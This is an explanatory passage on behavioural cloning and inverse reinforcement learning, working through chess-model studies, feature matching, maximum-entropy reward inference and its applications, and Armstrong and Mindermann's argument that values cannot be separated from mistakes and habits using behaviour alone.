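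*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a starker example. A tiger waits behind one of two doors and gold lies behind the other. The expert knows where the gold is and always opens that door. A clone without this knowledge learns to choose at random, because the expert opens each door half the time. The gold gives a reward of 10 and the tiger a penalty of 100, so opening a random door yields −45 on average (before a small discount for delay). Listening at the doors first would reveal the tiger for a penalty of only 1, but the expert never needed to listen, so the demonstrations contain no listening for the clone to copy.

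Omitted history can matter too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found that a model predicts people's chess moves substantially better if it receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one. The rules of chess barely require this history, but it helps because people form plans and stick to them.

### How closely chess models match human play

Chess is well suited to measuring how faithfully cloning copies people, because online servers keep huge numbers of games with the players' ratings, and chess engines can grade every move. The Maia models predict the move that a person of a given rating would make, including bad moves. The latest version, Maia-3 by Monroe and colleagues, predicted the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 positions from fast online games, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia and 55.9% for the best earlier system, Allie.

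*Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that even the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position, so the highest possible score for amateur play is far below 100%. A score of 57.1% therefore does not mean that the copy is 57.1% faithful. Matching scores can also rank a worse copy above a perfect one. A perfect copy of the driver, drawing speeds at random from the right mix, would match the driver's actual speed on only 38% of drives, while a policy of always going 55, which speeds more than the driver does, would match on 50%.

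A better test of fidelity compares how often the clone and the people make each kind of move. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) did this for blunders in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, and also tested what happens when the record omits something that affects people's moves. They trained two otherwise nearly identical models and gave only one of them the players' clock times and recent thinking times. People play much worse when short of time. The average move was 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than the engine's best when the player had plenty of time, and 136 centipawns worse when less than 5% of the starting time remained.

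Blunder rates measure carry-over if players want to avoid blunders, which seems a safe assumption, although the players were not asked. The table covers positions where the human player had less than 5% of their time left, and the models sampled their moves.

| Who chose the move | Blunders | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% | – |
| Model with the clock | 11.4% | 0.98 |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% | 0.82 |
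| Model with the clock set to show plenty of time | 9.0% | 0.78 |

When the clock is among its inputs, the sampled clone comes very close to the carry-over of 1 that the theory predicts. Without the clock, the clone has to average over hurried and unhurried play, so it plays too well under time pressure and slightly too badly otherwise. This difference is hard to see in move-prediction accuracy, where the two models' overall scores were only 0.73 percentage points apart.

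The bottom row of the table is the most useful for an engineer. Dziwniel and Lu kept the chess positions the same but told the model, falsely, that the player had plenty of time, and blunders fell by about a fifth. The improvement was only partial, perhaps because positions that arise in time trouble are harder to begin with. If the training data records a pressure on the expert, an engineer can later remove that pressure from the model's input. The same could work for the pay scheme in a van trained on a courier's driving, if the log included drives under different schemes.

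Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger model that takes the clock as an input, and compared it with Maia-3 on games from May 2026, after both models' training data ended. It predicted 56.8% of moves, against 55.5% for Maia-3, and its lead grew to almost five percentage points when players were nearly out of time. Maia-3 had never trained on such positions, because its developers excluded moves made after either player's clock fell below 30 seconds. When Dziwniel and Lu shuffled the clock data between positions, most of this lead disappeared, which suggests that the clock explains it more than other differences in training do.

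### Several experts in one log

Most logs pool many people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show that if k experts contribute equally, the policy with the lowest cross-entropy is simply the average of their policies:

clone(a|s) = [expert 1(a|s) + … + expert k(a|s)] / k

A clone trained on several drivers' pooled data may not behave like any of them. Suppose one driver always goes 50, another always goes 60, and the log contains an equal number of drives from each. A clone that samples its speed from the learned distribution goes 50 on half its drives and 60 on the other half. A clone trained with squared error goes 55 on all of them.

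Experts rarely contribute equal numbers of records. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general version, in which each expert's weight in a situation is the share of records there that came from that expert. If the driver who goes 60 is a courier with nine times as many drives as the other driver, the clone speeds on 90% of drives. Couriers' habits would dominate a log of city traffic because couriers drive more than other people, whether or not anyone thinks they drive well.

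Recording who is acting lets a model learn to imitate each demonstrator separately. Maia-3 takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can play like a beginner or like a strong club player without blending the two.

### When a clone does better than its experts

Reports of clones outdoing the expert are almost as old as behavioural cloning, although Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning is not generally meant to do this. In the early 1990s, Claude Sammut, Donald Michie and colleagues trained decision trees on logs of people flying a simulated aircraft, and the resulting autopilot flew more smoothly than the people had. Michie's group called this the clean-up effect. Human pilots overcorrect and lose concentration, but at different moments, so the logs contain few examples of each slip. The programs that build decision trees prune branches that rest on few examples, which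 removes most of the slips.

The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had found something similar in clinical judgement two decades earlier. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least" to "most" psychotic based on 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a model, a weighted sum of the scores, to predict that psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses. He then compared both the ratings and the models' predictions with the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's predictions correlated 0.31. The correlation was 0.39 for the most accurate psychologist and 0.43 for the most accurate model.

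The gain was small, and Goldberg's algebra shows why:

gain = G·Re·(1 − Rs) − C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

Here Re is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnoses (0.46), and Rs is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77). G is how closely predictions from the psychologist's weights agree with those from the best weights (0.68), and C is any skill the psychologist has beyond weighting the scores (0.08). The values in parentheses are for the typical psychologist. The model gained about 0.07 by being consistent and lost about 0.05 by missing that extra skill.

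Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, which by itself raised the correlation to 0.35. A model of the averaged ratings scored slightly lower, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a model could remove. Averaging raised G, which measures the quality of the weights, only from 0.68 to 0.72. If the psychologists had made independent errors in weighing the scores, G would have risen to about 0.98. Most of their errors were therefore shared, and remained in both the averaged ratings and the model of them.

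Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in chess, with far more data. They trained models on online games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and rated the models by having them play a chess engine. A model that samples from the average of its experts cannot beat the best of them, because an average never exceeds its highest member. But at a temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 played at around 1500. At that temperature a model almost always plays its most likely move, which works like a vote among the players and filters out blunders because different players tend to make different ones. In games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, with much larger gains in a few positions where a blunder would have badly hurt its chances.

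The model capped at 1500 did not improve on the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, whereas a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves in common positions were less varied. These players' remaining weaknesses may come from things that none of them knows, which a vote among them would not correct.

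In all these cases, errors cancel out if they are independent but not if they are shared. Independent errors can cancel out even when they are common. Abreu and colleagues invented a fictional world and had simulated experts write about it. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. A language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled. The experts' wrong answers far outnumbered their right ones, but were spread over so many alternatives that the correct answer was still the most common. Abreu and colleagues add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case choosing the most common answer fails.

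Clones can sometimes avoid shared misconceptions if the people who know most about a situation also supply most of its records. Lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, so their answers carry more weight on legal questions. The courier is an example of the opposite case, where the people who supply the most records may be the worst to copy.

When a group of drivers don't do what they say, whether a clone copies them depends on why. Suppose a hundred drivers all say they keep to the speed limit, but each lapses now and then, at different places and for different reasons. A clone that takes the most likely action will keep to the limit everywhere, even though nobody has told it what the limit is. If most of the drivers instead drift up to 55 because the surrounding traffic does, the clone will go 55 every time, and adding another thousand drivers won't correct this. The clone will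 also copy fast driving meant to impress if enough drivers do it.

People may also share low standards. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* that demonstrators often stop at whatever is good enough for them. A beginner landing a simulated spacecraft may be content with a slow, jerky descent as long as the craft doesn't crash. If nearly all beginners land that way, jerky movements are the most likely actions and the clone copies them. Shah and colleagues instead train a policy to beat the demonstrations on measures such as distance from the landing pad and speed of rotation. But someone has to decide that less rotation is better, because the log of landings doesn't contain that judgement.

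## What inverse reinforcement learning infers

Shah and colleagues had to decide for themselves that less rotation makes a better landing. IRL tries to infer such judgements from demonstrations. The engineer chooses features, which are numbers that describe a situation, such as the car's lane or its distance from the car in front. The engineer also picks a demonstrator model, then fits a reward function, usually by finding the weight on each feature that best explains the demonstrations under that model. A program then searches for the policy that earns the most reward.

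*Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023) describes standard reward learning as inferring what a perfectly rational agent appears to be optimising. The result depends on the data and on the engineer's choice of features and demonstrator model.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, that the learner will do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own reward function, comes from a short calculation. Write φ(s) for the list of features in situation s, each between 0 and 1, and w for the list of their weights. The reward is

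R(s) = w·φ(s)

where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The feature expectations of a policy π are

μ(π) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations that follow one another when π is in control, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later situations count for less. The policy's average total reward is then simply w·μ(π). If E is the expert's policy,

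|w·μ(π) − w·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. Abbeel and Ng assume that ‖w‖ is at most 1. If the learner's feature expectations are within a small distance ε of the expert's, their total rewards therefore also differ by at most ε. This is true for every permitted w, so the engineer doesn't need to know which one the expert has.

The driver on the 50 km/h road can be described with three features, one for each speed, that equal 1 on drives at that speed and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. A machine matches these averages if it picks a speed at the start of each drive with those probabilities. If the driver really cares only about going 60, the true weights are 0, 0 and 1, and the driver and the machine both earn 0.3 per drive. If the driver really cares only about keeping to 50, both earn 0.2. Carry-over is 1 in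 both cases. Whatever the driver's values are, the machine does as well by them as the driver does, even if the driver does badly.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls to ε. A random mixture of the collected policies, with one chosen at the start of each run, comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations.

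One of the researchers drove on a simulated motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The table shows four of these styles.

| Style demonstrated | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
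| Drive off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The researcher was playing a part and presumably does not like hitting cars, but the inferred reward for doing so is positive. The bottom two rows show that IRL can distinguish drivers whom a count of collisions would not. Both demonstrations contain the same amount of collision, but the weight on hitting cars is much larger for the driver who swerved to hit them than for the driver who ignored them. For the driver who ignored them, almost all the reward is for being in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, though they found that the values generally made sense.

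### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Many rewards can explain the same conduct. If every situation has a reward of zero, for instance, every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Many different policies can also match the same features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by choosing the probability distribution over paths that matches the features and is otherwise as even as possible. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

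P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

A path ζ is a whole sequence of situations and actions, such as a route across a city. f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is a case of Boltzmann choice, a demonstrator model in which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. The person is more likely to take better paths but sometimes takes worse ones.

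Fitting the reward means choosing θ to make the demonstrated paths ζ₁ to ζₘ as probable as possible, by maximising the log-likelihood

L(θ) = log P(ζ₁|θ) + … + log P(ζₘ|θ)

Per demonstration, the slope of L is

f̃ − Σ P(ζ|θ) f(ζ)

where f̃ is the average of f over the demonstrated paths and the sum runs over all possible paths. The sum is the average that the model predicts. At the maximum the slope is zero, so the two averages are equal and the fitted model matches the demonstrators' features. Abbeel and Ng's inequality then applies again. Even if θ is nothing like what the demonstrators care about, the model's paths earn the same average reward as theirs under any weighting of the chosen features.

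Boltzmann choice over single actions, a common alternative to Boltzmann choice over whole paths, gives different predictions. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally good routes connect two places, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Choosing among whole paths gives each route a probability of one third, while choosing at each junction gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

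### Rewards for the driver's three speeds

The driver makes one decision per drive, so a path is just a speed. With a separate reward for each speed, r50, r55 and r60, Boltzmann choice gives

P(55) = exp(r55) / [exp(r50) + exp(r55) + exp(r60)]

and similarly for 50 and 60. The likelihood is highest when these probabilities equal the driver's frequencies of 20%, 50% and 30%. Dividing one probability by another removes the denominator, so

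r55 − r50 = log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92

r60 − r50 = log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41

Adding the same amount to all three rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between the rewards matter. Setting r50 to 0 gives fitted rewards of 0, 0.92 and 0.41. The speed the driver claims to value has the lowest reward.

A policy that optimises these rewards goes 55 km/h on every drive, a carry-over of 1.25. A policy that samples its speed from the demonstrator model exceeds the limit on 80% of drives, a carry-over of 1. The clones in the previous section had the same scores for the same reason. When each speed on a single road has its own free reward, IRL only rewrites the driver's frequencies as logarithms.

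The results change if the engineer uses a coarser feature, such as speed alone, so that the reward is a weight times the speed in km/h. The fitted model then has to match only the driver's average speed of 55.5 km/h. A weight of 0.03 achieves this, with the car driving at 50, 55 and 60 km/h on about 28%, 33% and 38% of drives. The car breaks the limit on 72% of drives instead of 80%, so carry-over falls to 0.89, although nothing in the method was meant to make the car more law-abiding. Optimising the same reward gives a much worse result, because the reward keeps rising with speed and a car capable of 120 km/h will therefore drive at 120. Feature matching reproduces conduct only as far as the features describe it, and optimising the fitted reward can fail to reproduce even the conduct they do describe.

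Even if an engineer includes the driver's stated value as a feature, the learner can infer that the driver dislikes keeping to the limit. If the only feature is 1 when the car keeps to the limit and 0 when it doesn't, the best fit gives it a negative weight of log(0.5), or −0.69, because 50 appears half as often as the two faster speeds do on average.

### A different speed limit

The engineer's choice of features affects how an inferred reward applies to roads the expert never drove. On the 50 km/h road, the driver's favourite speed is 55 km/h, which is also 5 km/h or 10% over the limit. A reward for any of these fits the log equally well, but the three rewards lead to different speeds on roads with other limits, as the table shows for a policy that optimises each reward.

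| What the reward favours | Speed on the 50 km/h road | Speed on a 30 km/h street | Speed on a 110 km/h road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 55 km/h | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Driving 5 km/h over the limit | 55 | 35 | 115 |
| Driving 10% over the limit | 55 | 33 | 121 |

On the 30 km/h street, the difference between driving at 35 and 55 could decide whether a pedestrian survives a collision. More recordings from the original road won't help the engineer choose, because the limit there is always 50. A few recordings from a street with a different limit might help, as might asking the driver. A learner can use both the driver's answer and the recorded driving.

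Situations that the expert never enters cause a related problem. The commuter never drives on the pavement or takes the pointless loop around the industrial estate. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that IRL doesn't distinguish forbidden situations from merely unrewarding ones if the expert visits neither. If the road is later blocked, a car trained this way could treat the pavement as just another unrewarding detour. They propose learning a separate cost function for the constraints from demonstrators who obey them. That could work for the pavement, but it suits the speed limit less well because the commuter obeys it on only a fifth of drives.

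### Taxi routes

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on these features using a fifth of the usable trips. They then gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 other trips and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took.

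The learned model's routes matched the drivers' routes for 78.8% of the distance on average, against 72.4% for a model that always took the fastest route, judged by the usual speed of each road. The learned model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, and the fastest-route model did so on 43%. A cab driver who tells passengers "I take the quickest way" would be describing the fastest-route model, but the model with weights fitted to the drivers' behavior predicted their routes better. The driver's statement could still be true, because drivers may have known about traffic and roadworks that the road speeds left out. The researchers did not report asking the drivers how they chose their routes.

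### Altruism learned from two groups

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used IRL to infer something closer to a moral value. They proposed that machines could learn a community's values by watching its members, much as children do, and tested this with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked.

Each player controls a chef who earns 10 points for every three-onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. The chef on the left works close to the onions, while the chef on the right has to walk a long way to fetch them. The left-hand chef can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two sides, but this leaves less time for making soup. The other chef was a program, though participants thought it was another person. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

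The participants were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup delivered and Latino participants 0.24. The researchers had predicted this direction from earlier work on collectivist and individualist cultures. The groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, both at least twice the gap between the averages. Men made up 48% of the Latino participants but only 22% of the White participants, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that the group difference remained significant when they controlled for gender. For IRL, however, they sorted the recordings only by group, so the learned rewards may partly reflect the different mix of men and women.

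The demonstrations were 2,958 short recordings from the first round, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. About 16% ended at the bridge. A small neural network computed the reward from 18 numbers, including the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. Training used a version of the maximum-entropy method, which repeatedly computed a policy for the current reward, compared how often that policy and the people reached each situation, and adjusted the reward to reduce the difference. The researchers also trained two agents for comparison, one only on recordings that ended in sharing and the other only on recordings that didn't.

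Both groups' rewards strongly favoured having onions in one's own pot, which is the point of the game. The weight on the other chef having an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group, on a scale from 0 for the agent trained without sharing to 1 for the agent trained on sharing alone. The Latino group's weight was more than three times the White group's, but its participants had shared only 1.7 times as much, so the weights shouldn't be read as amounts of altruism.

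Oliveira and colleagues accept that supervised learning would also have produced an agent with each group's average behaviour. They argue that IRL has an advantage in new situations, and they tried two kinds. First they rearranged the kitchen in six ways that made helping easier or harder, without further training. In every layout, the agent trained on Latino participants had the higher "sharing ratio". This ratio is the average reward along a path that ends in sharing divided by the average along a path that ends in cooking, so it compares rewards in the new kitchens rather than counting the onions shared there.

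In the second test, a game about money, the agent could keep its savings or donate one unit to a poorer agent at each of 100 steps. Both agents had unpredictable expenses. The researchers translated the features by hand, so that "other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the learned weights and added a penalty for running out of money. The agent with the Latino group's weights donated more often than the one with the White group's, and agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the other had nothing.

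This result is weaker than it may seem, because once someone has decided that onions correspond to money, an agent with a larger weight on the other's resources can be expected to give more. No participants played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the two groups would differ in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running that experiment. They also cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the researcher framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of framing can alter people's generosity, a weight learned from a soup-making task may not predict their generosity in other settings.

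Oliveira and colleagues recorded participants' behaviour and demographic details, including political orientation, but did not ask how much they valued helping or what they intended towards the other player. The study shows that IRL can detect a difference in how two groups act, but not whether either group acted as it would say people should. Carry-over is therefore impossible to calculate.

The participants' conduct may not have expressed a lasting value. In the second round, they moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where half of them, chosen at random, received onions from a program. When they returned to the easier side in the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the rest hardly changed. A minute of help changed behaviour by about as much as the difference between the groups. IRL trained on the third round instead of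 the first would presumably have inferred a more generous reward from the same people. The stakes were also low, since participants received the same pay however many soups they delivered.

The method infers preferences from bad conduct in the same way as from good conduct. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a machine trained this way could learn prejudice and discrimination if they are common in the group it observes, and they suggest filters on its inputs and actions.

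### Doctors' treatment records

In medicine, unlike in the cooking game, an inferred reward can be compared with acknowledged aims, those of the doctors. Asoh, Shiro and colleagues, in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, studied 801 sequences of visits by heart patients to the University of Tokyo Hospital, 32,198 visits in all. They sorted patients into "normal", "medium" and "severe" by a blood test for long-term sugar levels, and treated each of 38 drug combinations as an action. They had based the reward on a doctor's opinion in earlier work, but here they inferred it from the prescriptions, using Boltzmann choice.

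The three rewards had to add to 1. The method gave 0.98 to "medium" and 0.01 to each of the others, which would mean that doctors want their patients to stay moderately ill. Asoh and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, since treatment aims to bring patients to "normal". They suggest that many patients were already at "medium" when they arrived, and that keeping them there may have been the best the doctors could do. They also suspect that their model was too simple and left out differences among doctors and patients.

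Their formula suggests another explanation. It converts rewards into probabilities by dividing by a sum over every pairing of sugar level and treatment, although a doctor can choose only the treatment. The model therefore handles the patient's condition as if the doctor had chosen it. Since 65% of the recorded conditions were "medium", that level would tend to get a high reward whatever the doctors wanted. The optimal prescriptions under the fitted reward also bore little resemblance to the doctors' own.

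Recorded decisions can also reveal goals that people leave out when they explain their choices. In *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that an intensive-care doctor may say a drug dose is meant to raise the patient's blood pressure, but not think to mention keeping it low to avoid the drug's dangers. They applied IRL to the records of 16,502 patients. Because doctors had told them in interviews that they think of measurements as acceptable or worrying, the researchers made the reward depend on ranges instead of exact values. A clinical expert who reviewed the result found that some parts made sense, including features he might not have remembered to list, while others looked like artefacts. One expert's review is modest evidence, and people can find reasons for almost any plausible list. Still, the method uses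 doctors' decisions to jog the expert's memory and his judgement to catch errors in the inference, neither of which is possible with one source alone.

Close agreement with clinicians' actions is weaker evidence about their aims. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a policy based on seven inferred reward parameters agreed with clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.6% of the time. The paper notes that the same behaviour may be optimal for many different rewards.

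Some researchers also use the inferred reward to judge the people it came from. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) fits a reward to clinicians' treatment of patients with low blood pressure or sepsis, and labels a decision suboptimal if it departs from this consensus. Leaving out such decisions produced policies that earned more reward in the low blood pressure cases. But the standard is what most clinicians appear to value, so a mistake that most of them make would pass as correct, and a doctor who rightly avoids it could be marked down. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) instead treats a clinician's override of a computer's recommendation as a reason to improve the recommendation. An unusual prescription may be a mistake, or the doctor may have noticed something about the patient that isn't in the records.

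## Telling values apart from mistakes and habits

A commuter may drive at 55 km/h from taste or from habit, and the log looks the same either way. The rewards fitted to the driver's log in the previous section (0 for 50 km/h, 0.92 for 55 and 0.41 for 60) rest on the assumption that the driver departs from the best option only at random. But people also depart from it in regular ways. A demonstrator model can allow for this by giving each option a habitual pull as well as a value:

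P(speed) is proportional to exp(value of that speed + habitual pull towards it)

Suppose the driver sincerely means "I keep to the limit" and values 50, 55 and 60 at 1, 0.5 and 0. Years of keeping up with faster traffic have also left a habit, with a pull of −1, 0.42 and 0.41 toward those speeds. Adding the values and the habit gives 0, 0.92 and 0.41, the same as the fitted rewards, so this driver produces exactly the same log. The table adds a third driver, who would love to go faster but has a cautious habit.

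| Account of the driver | Values of 50, 55 and 60 | Habitual pull | Speed that optimises the values | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes 55 and has no habits | 0, 0.92, 0.41 | 0, 0, 0 | 55 | 1.25 |
| Wants to obey the limit but has a habit of speeding | 1, 0.5, 0 | −1, 0.42, 0.41 | 50 | 0 |
| Wants to go fast but has a cautious habit | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.42, −0.59 | 60 | 1.25 |

The table could have many more rows, because any three values fit the log if the habitual pull is whatever remains after subtracting them from 0, 0.92 and 0.41. More drives would make the sums more precise, but even unlimited data would not show how each sum divides between values and habit. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. We therefore cannot tell from the log whether the driver's conduct or the driver's statement is the better guide to what the driver values.

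Watching the driver on an unfamiliar road might help separate values from habits, if the habits are specific to the old road and the values are not. But that is also an assumption. The driver could have the same habits on every road, and the new log would fit that explanation too.

### Every reward fits some demonstrator model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They write a person's policy as

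π = p(R)

where R is the person's reward function and p is a "planner", their word for a demonstrator model. The learner in their proof has ideal conditions. It knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. This is true because a planner can output the observed policy whatever the reward. If a driver always goes 55, a planner that always outputs "go 55" is compatible with the driver preferring 50, preferring 60 or wanting to crash.

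The machine can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously, where a policy's regret is how far it falls short of the best policy under the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the machine might adopt, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. The person's behaviour does not rule out that reward function.

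Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Adding a constant to every reward makes no practical difference, and watching a perfectly rational expert in enough different environments resolves most of the others, though more environments may not help if the expert's rationality is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that descriptions of what is cannot establish what ought to be.

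### Why the simplest account does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual preference for simple explanations does not rule out a planner that ignores the person's wishes, even though such a planner looks contrived. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

Any planner and reward that fit the person also determine the person's policy, because applying one to the other produces it. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. But a programmer who has the policy can build several absurd pairs from it with a few extra lines of code:

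| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The driver wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | The driver always does what they least want |

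These pairs are close to the simplest that fit the behavior. A sensible pair can also be turned into another, almost equally simple pair by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back. For example, a driver who wants to arrive safely and is fairly good at it acts exactly like one who wants to crash and is fairly bad at it.

The last part of the argument, that a sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers sway people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of their behaviour has to specify how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. None of this can be inferred from the policy alone, because someone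 first has to decide how much of a high bid comes from anchoring and how much from liking chocolate.

The conjecture is plausible, but part of the conclusion holds without it. Even if the sensible account were as simple as the absurd ones, the learner could not use simplicity to choose among them, and the reversed version of the sensible account would still be a candidate.

### Objections to the theorem

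Program length depends on the programming language. If a language had a one-character command for the correct account of human values, that account would be the simplest in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. The restriction seems fair, since designing the special language would require already knowing the correct account.

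Other measures of simplicity do not work much better. The absurd pairs remain simple when running time is counted as well as program length, at least if planners can read the code of a reward function. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone favours the pair in which the driver wants nothing. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs in the table, but still allows a pair that combines two of them, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

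A more practical objection is that people work out each other's wishes every day, and often agree. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. Nobody concludes that the student enjoys losing sleep and missing deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people manage this because they share "normative assumptions" about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022, *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*). These assumptions seem too obvious to state, and programmers may build them in without noticing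 when they "correct obvious errors" in their data.

The objection shows that the theorem does not prove machines can never learn what people want. Engineers can supply the shared assumptions, and IRL already does so crudely by assuming Boltzmann choice. But people share these assumptions least when they dispute whether an action was a mistake. Everyone agrees that a driver who hits a wall has made a mistake, while a traffic officer and a colleague who is late for work may disagree about whether driving 55 in a 50 zone is one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

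Examining how a person reasons might also separate their values from their mistakes and habits. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. The call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls because they are good, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's confident manner and calls because they are poor, she wants to flatter him. This method works only if the investigator knows which part of the reasoning represents her chance of winning, which is easy to identify in a program with labelled variables and hard to identify in a brain.

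*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes a richer assumption, that human values are rationally structured, so a machine can infer some of a person's values from others. It also raises the question of what a machine should do when a person wants something because of a false belief. A person may value smoking only because they wrongly believe it is harmless. A driver may go 60 in the belief that it saves a lot of time, when over 5 km it saves one minute. Correctly identifying both the value and the false belief would not settle whether the machine should help people do what they want now or what they would want if they knew the facts.

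### When the demonstrator model is slightly wrong

Any model of how people choose will be somewhat wrong, so an engineer needs to know how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people can depart from the standard demonstrator models before the inferred reward becomes wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how large the error in the reward can be. Their distance between two reward functions is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rankings are exactly opposite. The distance between the law-abiding driver's values (1, 0.5 and 0) and the fitted rewards (0, 0.92 and 0.41) is 0.85.

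Some errors are harmless. If the driver is twice as erratic as the engineer assumed, the fitted rewards are all half their true size, but their order is unchanged. In general, an engineer who assumes Boltzmann choice will infer a reward close to the person's true one only if the person acts like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward is close to the true one. The driver with a habit of speeding is far from meeting this condition.

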